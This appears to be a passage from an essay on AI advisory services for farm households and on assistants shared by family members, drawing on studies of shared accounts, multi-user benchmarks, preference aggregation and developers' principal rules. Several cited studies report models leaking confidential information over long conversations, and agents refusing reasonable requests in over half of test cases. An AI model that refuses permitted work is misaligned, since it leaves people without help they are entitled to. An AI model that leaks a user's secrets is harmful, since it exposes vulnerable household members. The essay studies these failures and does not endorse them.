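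Now suppose a service matches her phone number to her husband's Farmer ID. It tells her that she has crop insurance and that any payment for losses will come to her account, but the policy and the account are his. The service has treated her as the owner. It may have excellent guidance for women without land rights, but it will never use that guidance if the record it retrieves describes a man with a title. The audit could not detect this fault because it tested models on questions alone, without land records.

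The remedies can conflict. A chatbot could learn that a user is a woman and assume that she needs her husband's permission to spend money. That assumption would suit the invented wife but not a widow who holds her own land title, or a woman in Bihar who runs the farm while her husband works in a city. Ng'ang'a and colleagues recommend giving iShamba's future assistant each user's gender, with care to avoid stereotypes. But gender is only a rough guide to who controls a field, and on a shared phone the recorded gender may not be the user's.

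### The case that these services widen women's access

For many women, the realistic alternative is almost no advice. Collis and colleagues cite fewer than one adviser per 750 farmers in India and one per 1,000 in Kenya. An adviser who saw three farmers a day would need 250 working days to meet all 750 once. Most advisers are men, and the Ugandan video trial team noted that most programmes contact the male head of the household.

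A phone service can avoid both limits. A woman can call when she has a question, in her own language if the service supports it, without waiting for a visitor who may ask to speak to her husband. She does not need to be able to read, and with Bharat-VISTAAR's helpline she does not need a smartphone. Lists this large include many women even when most of the people on them are men. Kisan Sarathi alone has 5.6 million women registered, far more than advisers could visit.

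Design seems to affect how many women take part. The organisers of the five pilots chose teams partly for their plans to include women, and one team built its service specifically for women farmers and the advisers who work with them. Women made up 38 per cent of the people surveyed about those pilots, compared with 15 per cent of iShamba's participants. The figures come from different samples, so part of the gap may be due to how 60 Decibels found its respondents.

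Better access does not yet show that harvests have improved or that women have more influence. Collis and colleagues say the next step is to rigorously test the effects on yields and livelihoods. But the argument is strong for open phone lines, which anyone who can borrow a phone can call, and weaker for messages sent only to registered landholders.

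## AI assistants shared by a family

When family members share a phone, an AI assistant cannot tell which of them is asking a question. If they share a chatbot account, what one person wrote can also appear in another person's conversation. Families already share such accounts, although developers designed the software for one person.

### One role, one memory and one reward

The single-user assumption begins with the chat format. The software stores a conversation as a list of messages and labels each with a role, usually "system" for instructions from the company running the service, "user" for the person typing, or "assistant" for the model's replies. A developer could give each person a separate role, but none of the services that Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* did so. To put two people in one conversation, the researchers had to write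 both names into the text of a single user message. A typed name doesn't prove who wrote the message, since a husband can type his wife's name.

Many assistants also have a memory, which saves notes from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model receives with a new question. If a couple shares an account, both spouses' notes go into one file. Suppose the wife writes that she keeps some savings with her sister. When her husband later asks how they could pay for fertiliser, the model may receive her note along with his question, with nothing to show that she wrote it or that he doesn't know about the savings.

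Training reinforces the assumption. Developers first train a model on examples that pair a prompt x with one good reply y, so the model learns a single probability for each reply, p(y | x), no matter who sent the prompt.

Developers then collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies, and fit a reward model that gives each reply one score, r(x, y). The predicted chance that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

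σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a couple rates advice about their maize, and 70 per cent of the ratings favour selling because the husband has the phone more often. The best fit gives selling a score that is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, higher than storing. One person who mildly preferred selling, and chose it seven times in ten, would produce the same number. This is the same problem as inferring a couple's tastes from their joint purchases.

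In practice, developers collect most ratings from strangers, so a new model begins with a blend of many people's views.

### What happens on a shared account

In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who share accounts for chatbots and similar services, and interviewed 36. People most often shared with family members, whom 45 per cent of those surveyed named. About a fifth did not know how many people used their account.

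The most common rule on these accounts was to respect privacy, but people often broke it. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's chats, which usually leaves no trace. Many rules were known to only one person. In one couple, one spouse said looking at the other's chats was fine, while the other said privacy mattered even between spouses.

Money affected who made the rules. One owner who paid the whole fee claimed full control of the account, including "the authority to delete anything". If a husband pays for a couple's subscription, he may also gain a say over the record of what his wife asks the assistant.

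People who expect others to look also change what they write. Chen and colleagues, whose review covers this study, describe people sharing an assistant who left out sensitive details, deleted their history or moved to a private account. Some had written about a disagreement and later faced the other person over it. A wife who leaves a debt out of her question because her husband might read it will get advice that ignores the debt. The assistant then has incomplete information about her, mixed with information about her husband.

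Song and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and excluded people who did not share an assistant, so their study can't show how common sharing is or how often it causes trouble. Many people began sharing as a favour, such as one woman who typed the password into her husband's phone. A couple who use an assistant for recipes and holiday plans may lose nothing by sharing it, and save the price of a second subscription.

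### A formula for several users

Yang and colleagues write the task of an assistant with several principals as choosing an action a to

maximise Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), with a in F.

Uᵢ is the utility of user i, which covers completing the task, protecting private information and meeting the user's preferences. The weight wᵢ is how much that user counts. F is the set of actions the rules allow. An authority rule stops the assistant from granting a request that conflicts with one from someone with higher authority. An access rule lets it reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

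For a couple, the sum is w₁H + w₂W. If the two weights add to 1, this is the collective model, with w₁ as the husband's bargaining weight. Economists infer that weight from couples' behavior, but here someone has to set it before the assistant can act. The table applies four choices of weights to the farm couple, who have 100 to divide between house repairs and schooling.

| How the designer sets the weights | Husband's weight | Recommended spending on repairs |
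|---|---|---|
| The husband has authority | 1 | 80 |
| Copy the couple's present balance of power | 0.7 | 62 |
| Count both equally | 0.5 | 50 |
| The wife has authority | 0 | 20 |

The couple's tastes are the same in every row, so the difference between 20 and 80 comes entirely from the designer. Copying the present balance means that a wife with little say at home also has little say with the assistant, even though the choice may look neutral.

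Even with equal weights, the assistant's recommendations depend on how the designer measures utility. If the assistant recorded the wife's utility on a scale ten times as large as her husband's, equal weights would lead it to recommend spending about 25 on repairs instead of 50. The choice of scale does not matter to an economist who estimates the weights, because it changes the estimated weights but not the predicted purchases. But a designer who fixes the weights in advance must also decide how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

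The simple collective model assumes that couples waste nothing, so it has no counterpart to the access rule, which accepts some waste in return for privacy. For example, the best plan for the farm might be to spend the wife's hidden savings on fertiliser. An assistant that must keep her savings secret cannot suggest this to her husband, so it has to recommend a worse plan.

The assistant's choice is also only a recommendation. If it counts both spouses equally but the husband has most of the power, he can ignore what it recommends.

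Yang and colleagues built fixed weights into their tests and left the general problem of combining different people's preferences to later work. Their results therefore measure how well a model follows stated rules about several users, not whether those rules are fair.

### Where the problem comes from

The formula builds on research into assistance games, in which a person knows their own goals and a machine tries to help while learning those goals from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people who may want different things.

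When several people share an assistant, one of them may gain by misleading it. If the assistant maximises the sum of everyone's utility, a husband who wants repairs can exaggerate how much he wants them. Voting theory suggests this is hard to avoid. When there are at least three possible outcomes, every voting rule that doesn't let one person dictate the result sometimes gives somebody a reason to misstate their preferences.

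Fickinger and colleagues studied a game in which people first choose among several options for themselves while an assistant watches, after which the assistant chooses for everyone. This discourages pretending, because people have to live with the choices they make for show. Suppose a husband loses 2 points a week by spending more on repairs than he really wants, and gains 1 point a week for the next twelve weeks if the assistant believes him. If it watches for four weeks, he loses 8 points and gains 12. If it watches for eight weeks, he loses 16, so pretending is no longer worthwhile. A chatbot that relies on what people type lacks this protection, since they lose nothing by exaggerating in a message.

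In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when a system doesn't know who gave each rating. They call such missing information hidden context. They proved that the usual method of learning preferences then ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each option by how often it wins when people compare it with the others.

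This can produce a poor compromise. In a hypothetical example, a couple can sell all their spare maize, sell half or store it all. The husband gives 60 per cent of the ratings on their account, and each spouse always picks the option they like better. The last column shows the sum of the spouses' utilities, weighted 0.6 for the husband and 0.4 for his spouse.

| Option | Husband's utility | Wife's utility | Comparisons won | Weighted sum |
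|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell all | 10 | 0 | 60% | 6 |
| Sell half | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9 |
| Store all | 0 | 10 | 40% | 4 |

Selling half would suit both of them almost perfectly, and it has the highest weighted sum even though the husband's preferences get more weight. But the system would learn to recommend selling everything, because comparisons record which option is preferred, not by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. Selling everything would then have some very high scores and some very low ones, which would show that the raters disagree. They applied the method to chatbot training data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. For a family, the method could reveal a disagreement, but it would not identify who was typing.

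Later researchers have worked on combining people's preferences and on keeping their information apart. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 project that trained a language model to find agreement among people with different views. Chen and colleagues describe more recent systems that tie each request to a record of the user's permissions. They also describe tests of whether a shared memory deletes what a user asks it to. In one test, models leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one chats. In another, assistants planning group trips missed some travellers' preferences, broke the group's constraints and served some people better than others. Chen and colleagues found no system that reliably turned several people's wishes into a workable and fair plan.

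### What 26 models did in a simulated office

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests covering three tasks, and ran 26 language models on it. The users in the tests were invented employees, such as a chief executive, a senior engineer and an intern, each with an authority level from 1 to 10.

In the instruction task, the model receives requests from several employees at once. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks for help continuing it. The model must choose which requests to follow, giving priority to the person with more authority when requests conflict, and then carry them out exactly.

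In the access task, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer the head of human resources and refuse an engineer, even one who falsely claims to have permission. In the meeting task, it must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend, and ask for any availability it does not yet know.

The table gives results for three of the newer models. The two accuracy columns show how often each model followed instructions correctly when users' requests agreed and when they conflicted.

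| Model | Accuracy, requests agree | Accuracy, requests conflict | Confidential information protected | Authorised users served | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Nearly all the models were less accurate when requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest falls, from 86 to 62 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever leaked confidential information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer.

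Several models also got worse at protecting information as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will keep a wife's secret through months of questions from her husband.

### How much of this comes from having several users

Further tests on four older models make it less certain that accuracy fell because disagreement confused the models. Yang and colleagues took the cases with conflicting requests and gave the models only the request of a person with the highest authority. If competing requests had caused the errors, removing them should have improved accuracy.

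Removing the competing requests raised accuracy by 6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Qwen3-30B, but lowered it by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 88 per cent when requests agreed, 77 per cent when they conflicted, and 78 per cent when the competing requests were removed. For GPT-5.2 at least, most of the gap between agreeing and conflicting requests probably arose because the instructions in the conflict cases were harder to carry out, even when they came from a single user.

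The privacy results are also mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by about 7 points over the conversation when the model was alone with the person trying to get the information, and by 20 when others were present. The other three models protected information better when others were present. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when legitimate users took part, but leaked in 32 per cent of conversations when it was alone with the person seeking the information. All four models served authorised users better when nobody else was there.

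Tests of scheduling meetings provide the clearest evidence that several users are harder to serve than one. When a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, the success rates of all four models rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Keeping track of who had said what was a large part of the difficulty, and an assistant planning a family's week would face the same problem.

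All of this took place in imaginary offices, and another language model played the users. When a weaker model played them, the success rate for meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute scores depend partly on the simulation.

The larger problem is that a marriage usually has no agreed equivalent of a company's ranks. In the instruction task, the model can look up whose request should prevail. A husband and wife who disagree about the maize have no such ranks, and a designer who assigned them would be settling the argument. The meeting task is closer to family life because it counts people equally, but it is mostly about fitting calendars together, and one person's free slot does not harm anyone else.

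For real use, Yang and colleagues would base authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent rather than a fixed ranking, and would let users contest an assistant's decision. On the invented farm, ownership would favour the husband, who holds the title, but any understanding that his wife runs the maize plot would favour her. The couple would still have to agree which rule applied.

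The researchers also gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to go by the stated authority. Three of the four models did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about 7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on the usual meaning of the titles. An assistant might similarly defer to a husband after a couple had told it that the wife decides about maize, though the office tests did not cover this.

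### Research in homes

Most research on shared assistants is about settings other than households. Chen and colleagues found 118 distinct risks in 58 studies published up to September 2026. Six involved households, eight involved shared accounts, conversations or custom-built assistants, and 31 involved companies and other organisations.

Of the 118 risks, 52 concerned information reaching the wrong person, 21 concerned authority and control of resources, and 20 involved mistakes about who was speaking or whose turn it was. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the risks, had suggested one for another 70, and had none for the remaining 16.

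These numbers describe what researchers have studied, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of how often harm occurs. There may be only six household cases because homes have few problems or because few people have looked for them. The review also included only studies that identified a risk, so it cannot show whether families gain more than they lose from a shared assistant.

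Chandra and Navneet's (2025) *Plural Voices, Single Agent* is one of the few attempts to build an assistant for a whole household. In interviews, people complained about how home assistants treated different members of the family. One man said that when everyone spoke at once, "it always answers my wife first". A child who wanted to help plan a film night said the assistant had listened only to the father. An older adult could not tell why it had helped a grandson with a game before dealing with a medication reminder.

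Chandra and Navneet's app tells people apart by their voices and tries to settle conflicting requests. In one trial, four members of a family made requests at midnight. A child wanted to play noisily, an adult wanted to celebrate, another person wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted the lights and television off. Chandra and Navneet report that the app answered all four sensibly, while the groups of other models they tried often produced irrelevant or garbled text.

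Thirty-six people tested the app and rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average, which shows that these particular people liked it. Their comments can reveal faults and useful features. For example, one person who found text hard to follow suggested short video clips, and the developers added them.

They say much less about families in general, because all 36 testers came from three families. Relatives share a home and a history, and one quarrel could lower everybody's score. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by

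1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people per family and ρ is how closely relatives' answers resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 12 people per family and a modest ρ of 0.3, the 36 testers provide about as much information as 8 unrelated people.

A satisfaction score also cannot show whether the app was fair. A wife might be pleased with an assistant that usually sides with her husband if she never sees what else it could have advised. The comparison with other systems is uncertain too, because the paper's fairness scores are inconsistent. They are 90 per cent for the app and 85 for its rivals in the abstract, but 82 and 61 in the introduction.

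The app also gives parents the authority to monitor how their children use it. Every evening it sends them a report, and it alerts them if a child raises certain sensitive topics. Many parents would want this, and a warning about self-harm could save a life. But it means that when children talk to the assistant, they are also partly communicating with their parents.

For *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), Wen, Liu and Yao interviewed 13 pairs of one parent and one teenager in the United States, then asked each pair to imagine AI agents for their home. The families preferred several agents with separate roles, such as household manager, tutor and therapist, and limits on what each could pass on. The teenagers wanted more control over what their parents would learn. These preferences might change once families lived with real agents. Only one parent from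 each family took part, so the study does not cover disagreements between spouses.

### Whom developers tell the assistant to serve

Developers also write rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should consider, such as third parties in a conversation.

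The chapter *Understanding Principals* lists three types of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should trust each type differently. The constitution also allows for several users at once. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them and can give them authority over different matters, as an organisation would.

In principle, an operator running a farm service could give the wife authority over the maize and her husband authority over the cattle. The operator would first have to know which spouse makes which decisions, and Claude would have to know which of them was typing. Without that information, whoever is typing is the user. The absent spouse is at most a third party, whose interests count but whose instructions Claude has not received.

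That still gives the absent spouse some protection. If a husband asked for help emptying his wife's savings account, Claude should consider the harm to her. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". That purview is fairly clear for a single person, but the farm couple disagree about whether the spare maize falls within the husband's, the wife's or both.

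OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the corresponding document for its models, also ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from developers who build on its models, which generally take priority over users' instructions. This ranking can settle a conflict between a company and its customer, but not one between two people who both write as the user. According to Song and colleagues, OpenAI's terms of service prohibit shared accounts, but the researchers' interviews suggest that people still share them.

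An assistant could instead take one person's side openly. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested agents that represent one person in dealings with another, for instance by selling a used car without revealing the lowest price the seller would accept. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind. Of 13 models, nine failed in fewer than a fifth of the test cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing reasonable requests. Instructions and extra training could make an agent leak less, but the agent then refused more requests it should have granted.

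An assistant's loyalty to its current user suits a car sale because the buyer and seller know they are on opposite sides and can each bring an agent. On a couple's shared account, the wife is the client when she types and the other party when her husband does. On Monday, the assistant could help her plan how to keep the couple's maize, and on Thursday it could use what it learned to help him argue for selling it.

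## Ways to identify and serve several decision makers

The farm service could record who manages each plot, ask callers whose decision they are calling about, or speak to both spouses. Each takes time or money, and several require personal data that could harm someone in the household if the wrong relative saw it.

### A manager for each plot or task

The smallest change to the hypothetical farm's record is to add a second name. The ministry keeps the husband as title holder and lists his wife as manager of the maize plot, with a phone number that reaches her. The armyworm warning then goes to her, and the service can fit its advice to her means instead of her husband's.

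Farm surveys traditionally question one man, the "holder", and often do not ask who else manages the work, as Hillesland, Slavchevska and colleagues explain in *Beyond the sex of the holder*. They used Ugandan data from a set of questions about farm decisions to examine how far this misrepresents women's part in those decisions. Choosing a respondent at random makes national averages fairer, but it does not identify whom a service should call.

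One name per plot may still be too few, because a wife may choose the seed while her husband buys the fertiliser and sells the crop. Asking who decides on each of five tasks for three plots takes fifteen questions. At a minute each, they would add 15 minutes to every registration, or more than 27 million hours for India's 110 million Farmer IDs. A service can avoid most of this time by asking only about the decisions it advises on. It also has to ask again from time to time, since a wife may take over the cattle when her husband leaves for a job in the city.

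### How to ask who decides

The wording of a question about who makes household decisions can affect whether spouses agree on the answer. The World Bank's *Why do spouses disagree about who makes household decisions?* describes a survey of 421 farming couples in the Philippines. When interviewers asked who made decisions in a given area, spouses disagreed about half the time, and wives were 17 per cent more likely than husbands to say that the couple decided jointly. When each spouse had to name the one person who usually makes the final decision in a disagreement, 80 per cent of couples gave the same answer.

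The researchers conclude that husbands and wives mostly agree on who takes part in a decision, but disagree on whether taking part makes someone a decision maker. Some of the improvement in agreement may come from the format, because a forced choice leaves fewer ways to disagree. If each spouse independently named the husband nine times out of ten, their answers would match 82 per cent of the time by chance. A register that kept only the person with the final say would also leave out a wife who takes part in every decision. A service should therefore ask both who is involved and who settles a disagreement.

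In *Using machine learning and qualitative interviews to design a five-question survey module*, Jayachandran, Biradavolu and Cooper (2023) looked for a short way to measure a woman's agency, her ability to make choices about her life and act on them. They held long, open-ended interviews with 209 married women in the Indian state of Haryana and scored each woman's agency. They also asked the women 63 closed questions. To find the questions that best predicted the interview scores, they ran a statistical method that discards weak predictors on 1,000 random halves of the data. The table shows how often the method selected the top five questions.

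| Question | Chosen in |
|---|---|
| Do others hear her opinion before an expensive purchase, such as a cow? | 85% of searches |
| Does she need permission to buy clothes for herself? | 76% |
| May she buy things in the market without asking her partner? | 74% |
| May she visit women in other neighbourhoods? | 59% |
| Whom does she consult about her children's health care? | 58% |

The average of the five answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the interview score, compared with a typical 0.25 for five questions picked at random. The short module therefore accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation between women (0.54 squared), which is useful for comparing large groups but too rough for deciding how to treat one woman. The correlation would probably be lower elsewhere, because the researchers chose and tested the questions on the same women, and because the question about visiting neighbours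 suits north India, where families often restrict women's movements.

None of the general questions about a woman's power reached the top five. A farm service can apply this by asking "Who decides when to sell this maize?" instead of "Who is in charge?" But the module would not identify who manages a plot, since it measures a woman's position across her whole life.

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index has a similar limit. According to IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment Measurement Tools* (2025), 280 organisations in 69 countries have used the index since 2012. It uses interviews with a man and a woman in the same household, which avoids relying on one spouse's account. In 2023, IFPRI launched a shorter measure that takes less than 15 minutes and fits into large national surveys. These tools can show whether women in a district gained influence after an AI service arrived, but to route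 a message about a particular field, the service needs to know who makes decisions about that field.

### Asking at the start, and labelling the advice

An assistant can also ask the person using it whether a decision is theirs, someone else's or shared. Asking gives current information and works on a borrowed phone without identifying anyone. But the assistant cannot check the reply, and farmers who text two words to iShamba may not want to answer questions before they get help. The assistant should ask only when the answer would change its advice, as it would for a loan secured on the land.

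A related idea is to label the advice instead of the person. In April 2025, twenty specialists from a consortium working on AI farm advice met to discuss its design. *Asking the right questions*, by Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju, reports the group's proposal to classify each recommendation as personal, household or community in scope. The tool would also prompt farmers to consult peers or farm advisers before acting. On the invented farm, the wife's choice of weeding day might be personal, selling the stored grain would concern the household, and spraying near a shared well would concern the community.

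Labels work even when the service cannot identify who is typing, and they take almost no effort to display. They could also remind a husband that other people depend on the maize. But families differ in who makes each decision. Weeding may be one person's decision in one home and a joint decision in another, so a fixed label could turn a decision that a wife makes alone into one she is expected to discuss.

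The proposal came from a discussion and still needs a trial. In a follow-up, *Asking the right question*, Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues (2026) recommend standard tests of how well farm advisers respond to differences between women's and men's circumstances. They also used adversarial testing, writing questions designed to expose a model's faults. A useful test for labels would present the same question from a widow, a wife with her own plot and a wife who works on her husband's, and check whether the label changed when it should.

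### The CGIAR adviser

In 2025, CGIAR, the network of farm research centres to which IFPRI belongs, worked with iShamba on an AI adviser that takes gender into account. According to CGIAR Gender News' *Mind the gap*, the team refined OpenAI's GPT-5 to consider gender, language and culture in its replies.

The team began with the problems it had found with women's questions to iShamba. *Leveraging AI for Inclusive Climate Services in Kenya (and Beyond)* (Ng'ang'a and Grossi, 2025) reports that questions in languages other than English often got shorter and less informative answers. Women also used local measures such as the debe and the gorogoro, which were not always interpreted correctly in the replies. Misreading a measure could lead to the wrong fertiliser dose, even if the adviser understood the crop well.

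People then rated the model's answers, and the team used the ratings to train it further. An answer counted as satisfactory if it scored at least 1 out of 2 on each of four measures. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 62 to 83 per cent, and average accuracy from 1.53 to 1.95 out of 2.

Ng'ang'a, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, showed AI-written advice to 120 farmers in four counties. The farmers rated its clarity 1.58 out of 2 but had significant reservations about its cultural fit and how well it included women. Many trusted extension officers or local radio more.

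The answers improved, but that doesn't show whether a woman can act on them. To find that out, asking her directly whether she controls the field, the cash or the harvest would help more than recording each user's gender, as the team plans to do.

### Separate profiles and memories

Giving each spouse a profile would stop the wife's notes from appearing in her husband's chats. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a memory system from Microsoft that does this for many users at once. A language model labels each new note as private or public, and the software then applies a fixed rule:

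user u can retrieve note m if m is public, or if m belongs to u.

The software applies this rule before the assistant sees any notes, so a husband cannot persuade the assistant to reveal a private note it never received. This is safer than giving a model all the notes and instructing it to keep some private, because models in the simulated office kept secrets imperfectly.

The system's weak point is that it can mislabel notes. Johnson and colleagues tested it on 672 simulated messages from 93 users in coding, customer support, education and travel planning, and it labelled 96 per cent of notes correctly. If a wife saves 20 sensitive notes and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent. The true risk may be higher or lower, because the errors could include public notes labelled private as well as private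 notes labelled public, and the test did not cover family life.

Two labels are also too few for a family. Both spouses should see "We have ten bags of maize" but the neighbours should not, so the system would need a third label for the household. The rule protects the wife only if the software can identify who is typing. A PIN for each profile would help, but her husband can demand hers, and he can see from a locked profile that there is something he cannot read.

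### Two messages or one conversation

Sending the same advice to both partners means neither has to rely on the other to pass it on. It is cheap where both have phones, and the sender does not have to judge who makes the decisions. The Ugandan video trial did not test this approach, because couples in its joint group watched together. Lecoutere and colleagues suggest that husbands in that group may have become more accepting of their wives' involvement. But the wives' own harvests increased only when they watched alone, so messages to both spouses may help couples coordinate without benefiting wives as much as advice sent to them alone.

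A trial in Côte d'Ivoire suggests that joint sessions can be useful. The World Bank's *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* reports that a rubber growers' association offered cheap seedlings and training to farming households. The lead farmer, always a man, attended the training alone in one group and had to bring his wife in another. Farmers in both groups wrote a two-year plan for their rubber fields.

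Two years later, men who had trained alone had planted 140 more trees than a comparison group, and couples had planted 290 more. The men who trained alone had also lost about 26 per cent of the value of their harvests, probably because planting took labour away from other crops, while couples had no significant loss. The couples' plans listed more tasks, assigned more of them to named people and gave the wife more jobs of her own, although couples did not know more about rubber than the men who trained alone.

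Wives in the couples group gained no more say over income than the other wives did. Rubber trees also take about six years to produce latex, so the trial could not yet show whether the extra trees were profitable. The trial still gives an AI service a specific method to copy. Half of the participants in the Chennai game dropped their joint guess when they could answer privately, so people may be more likely to keep to a written plan with a name beside each job than to a spoken agreement. The drawbacks are the time it takes to bring two busy people together and the risk that one of them will not speak freely in front of the other.

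### What a finer record can expose

Every remedy that separates the spouses' information creates something that one of them could find. In Bangladesh, Ambler and colleagues found that couples disagreed most about the assets that are easiest to hide. A service that asked each spouse what they owned and stored the answers side by side would therefore reveal most about the things a wife had concealed.

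Jayachandran and colleagues offered 443 women in Haryana a choice between cash for themselves and cash for their husbands. They expected women with little agency to want the money for themselves, and many did. But some women with very low agency never chose their own cash, because they regarded money as men's business or feared their husbands would find out and be angry.

On a shared phone, a husband can read his wife's messages without any technical skill. Even a seemingly harmless reminder, such as "your savings group meets on Friday", can reveal that she saves. Official records can also hurt her. If a welfare agency learns that she earns a little from eggs, it might raise the family's score and stop a payment, and her relatives would know that her income was the reason.

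Identifying speakers by voice would remove the need for PINs, but the service would first need a sample of each person's voice. A device that listened at home would also pick up children and guests who had not agreed to it. Checking voices only on phone calls is less intrusive, but still produces a log of who asked what and when.

These dangers are a reason to collect less, but they do not justify keeping only the husband's name. A wife who is not in the register avoids some of these risks, but she may miss the pest warning and the insurance. The service can record "contact for the maize plot" without recording who keeps the income from it. It can also leave private subjects out of text messages, delete old questions and let people decline to answer.

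### Violence after women gain money or information

Researchers disagree about how a husband will react when his wife gains resources. She may be safer because she can afford to leave, or he may turn to violence to regain control. *The Effect of Female Economic Empowerment Interventions* (Eggers del Campo and Steinert, 2022) combined 19 randomised trials with 44,772 participants in low- and middle-income countries. On average, programmes that strengthened women's economic position reduced emotional, sexual and physical violence by the women's partners. Some trials found increases, mainly in husbands controlling their wives' behaviour and taking charge of the money.

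Research on cash transfers and intimate partner violence has similar findings. In *Theoretical Underpinnings and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Cash Transfers*, Baranov, Cameron and colleagues (2021) conclude that most studies find less violence or no change on average. Some found more violence among particular groups, such as women with little schooling whose husbands had even less. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action cites 14 studies in which physical or sexual violence fell by an average of 4 percentage points and emotional violence by 2 points. J-PAL's *The impacts of economic interventions on intimate partner violence* describes two trials in which transfers of cash or food cut violence by 19 to 52 per cent, and three in which cash helped some women but not others.

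Money also relieves stress over household bills, which advice may not do. A trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra comes closer to measuring the effect of information alone. The government had added married women's names to the ownership documents for their homes. Vardani (2025), in *A House for Two*, found that a year later every woman in her sample was an owner on paper, but only 26 per cent recognised it. She randomly selected some of the 1,783 households to have both spouses told about the change and given a copy of the document.

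In about two-thirds of the households, neither spouse had known. In those households, the campaign raised the share of wives who called themselves owners by 54 percentage points, and the share of husbands who agreed by 40 points. Five months later, the women's share of spending on personal goods was 40 per cent higher than in households outside the campaign, and the men's alcohol consumption was a third lower. Domestic violence had not changed.

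That average may combine opposite effects. Violence fell in households where the wife already knew about her rights and her husband did not. Vardani's further analysis suggests that violence rises when the wife becomes more convinced of her rights and falls when the husband does. This finding is less certain than the main results because belief in the campaign could not be assigned.

It nevertheless complicates the Ugandan advice to inform wives alone. A private lesson on weeding gives a wife an advantage without challenging what her husband owns, whereas news that she owns half the house affects him directly. A service might reasonably send the lesson to her alone and the news to both. But it should not rely on averages to judge safety. If a service made life more dangerous for one in a thousand of its million women users, it would harm a thousand women, even if violence fell overall.

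### Whose preferences should count

Better records can show who is asking and what each spouse wants, but they don't resolve disagreements. When spouses disagree, an assistant that recommends one answer must weigh their wishes against each other.

If the assistant counts both adults equally, the designer never has to tell one why they matter less than the other. A husband also gets no extra weight for controlling the phone, the title or the cash. This is hard to do in practice because the assistant must compare how strongly two people feel, and either of them can exaggerate.

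Giving more weight to whoever has authority over the matter respects a division of work the couple already accept. The person who runs the maize plot knows how dry the store is and how much the family eats, and will have to do the work that follows. But authority to grow a crop may not include authority to sell it. If custom puts men in charge of everything valuable, this rule will usually favour the husband while appearing to follow the couple's own arrangement.

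A cautious adviser might copy the couple's existing balance of power for the wife's sake, although this sounds harder to defend. The couple are likely to carry out the advice, and she avoids facing a husband who is angry that a machine took her side. A ministry or a software company also has no obvious mandate to rearrange a marriage. But the husband's power may rest on threats, and the assistant would then be rewarding them.

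The assistant can also decline to arbitrate. It would give both spouses the same facts, explain the likely results of each choice and leave the decision to them. This approach doesn't require private data or weighting one spouse's preferences against the other's, and it respects both people's right to run their own lives. The more powerful spouse will often prevail, as they would have without the assistant, but the other will at least have the same facts.

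When a service only gives advice, declining to arbitrate between spouses is the most defensible default because it depends least on things the service cannot know. This default stops working once an assistant can act, since the assistant must either place a sell order or not. The couple should set the rule for such actions themselves, one matter at a time and before a dispute begins. If they have not, the service should require both spouses to agree to anything costly that they cannot undo.

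### Selling the stored maize

On the invented farm, the store holds ten spare bags of maize. On Monday the wife tells the assistant she means to keep them until the lean months before the next harvest. On Thursday a message from the same phone asks whether to sell all ten now.

When the assistant cannot tell which family member wrote a request about selling stored grain, it should first ask whether anyone else in the family is counting on the grain. It should ask this of everyone who wants to sell stored food. If it asked only when it held a note from, for example, a wife, the question would reveal to her husband that she had written one.

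Next come the facts, which are the same for both spouses. Let P₁ be the price of a bag today, P₂ the expected price in the lean months, d the share of the grain that pests will destroy, and r the interest on the husband's loan over that time. Keeping the maize is worth more than selling it to repay the loan if

(1 − d)P₂ > (1 + r)P₁.

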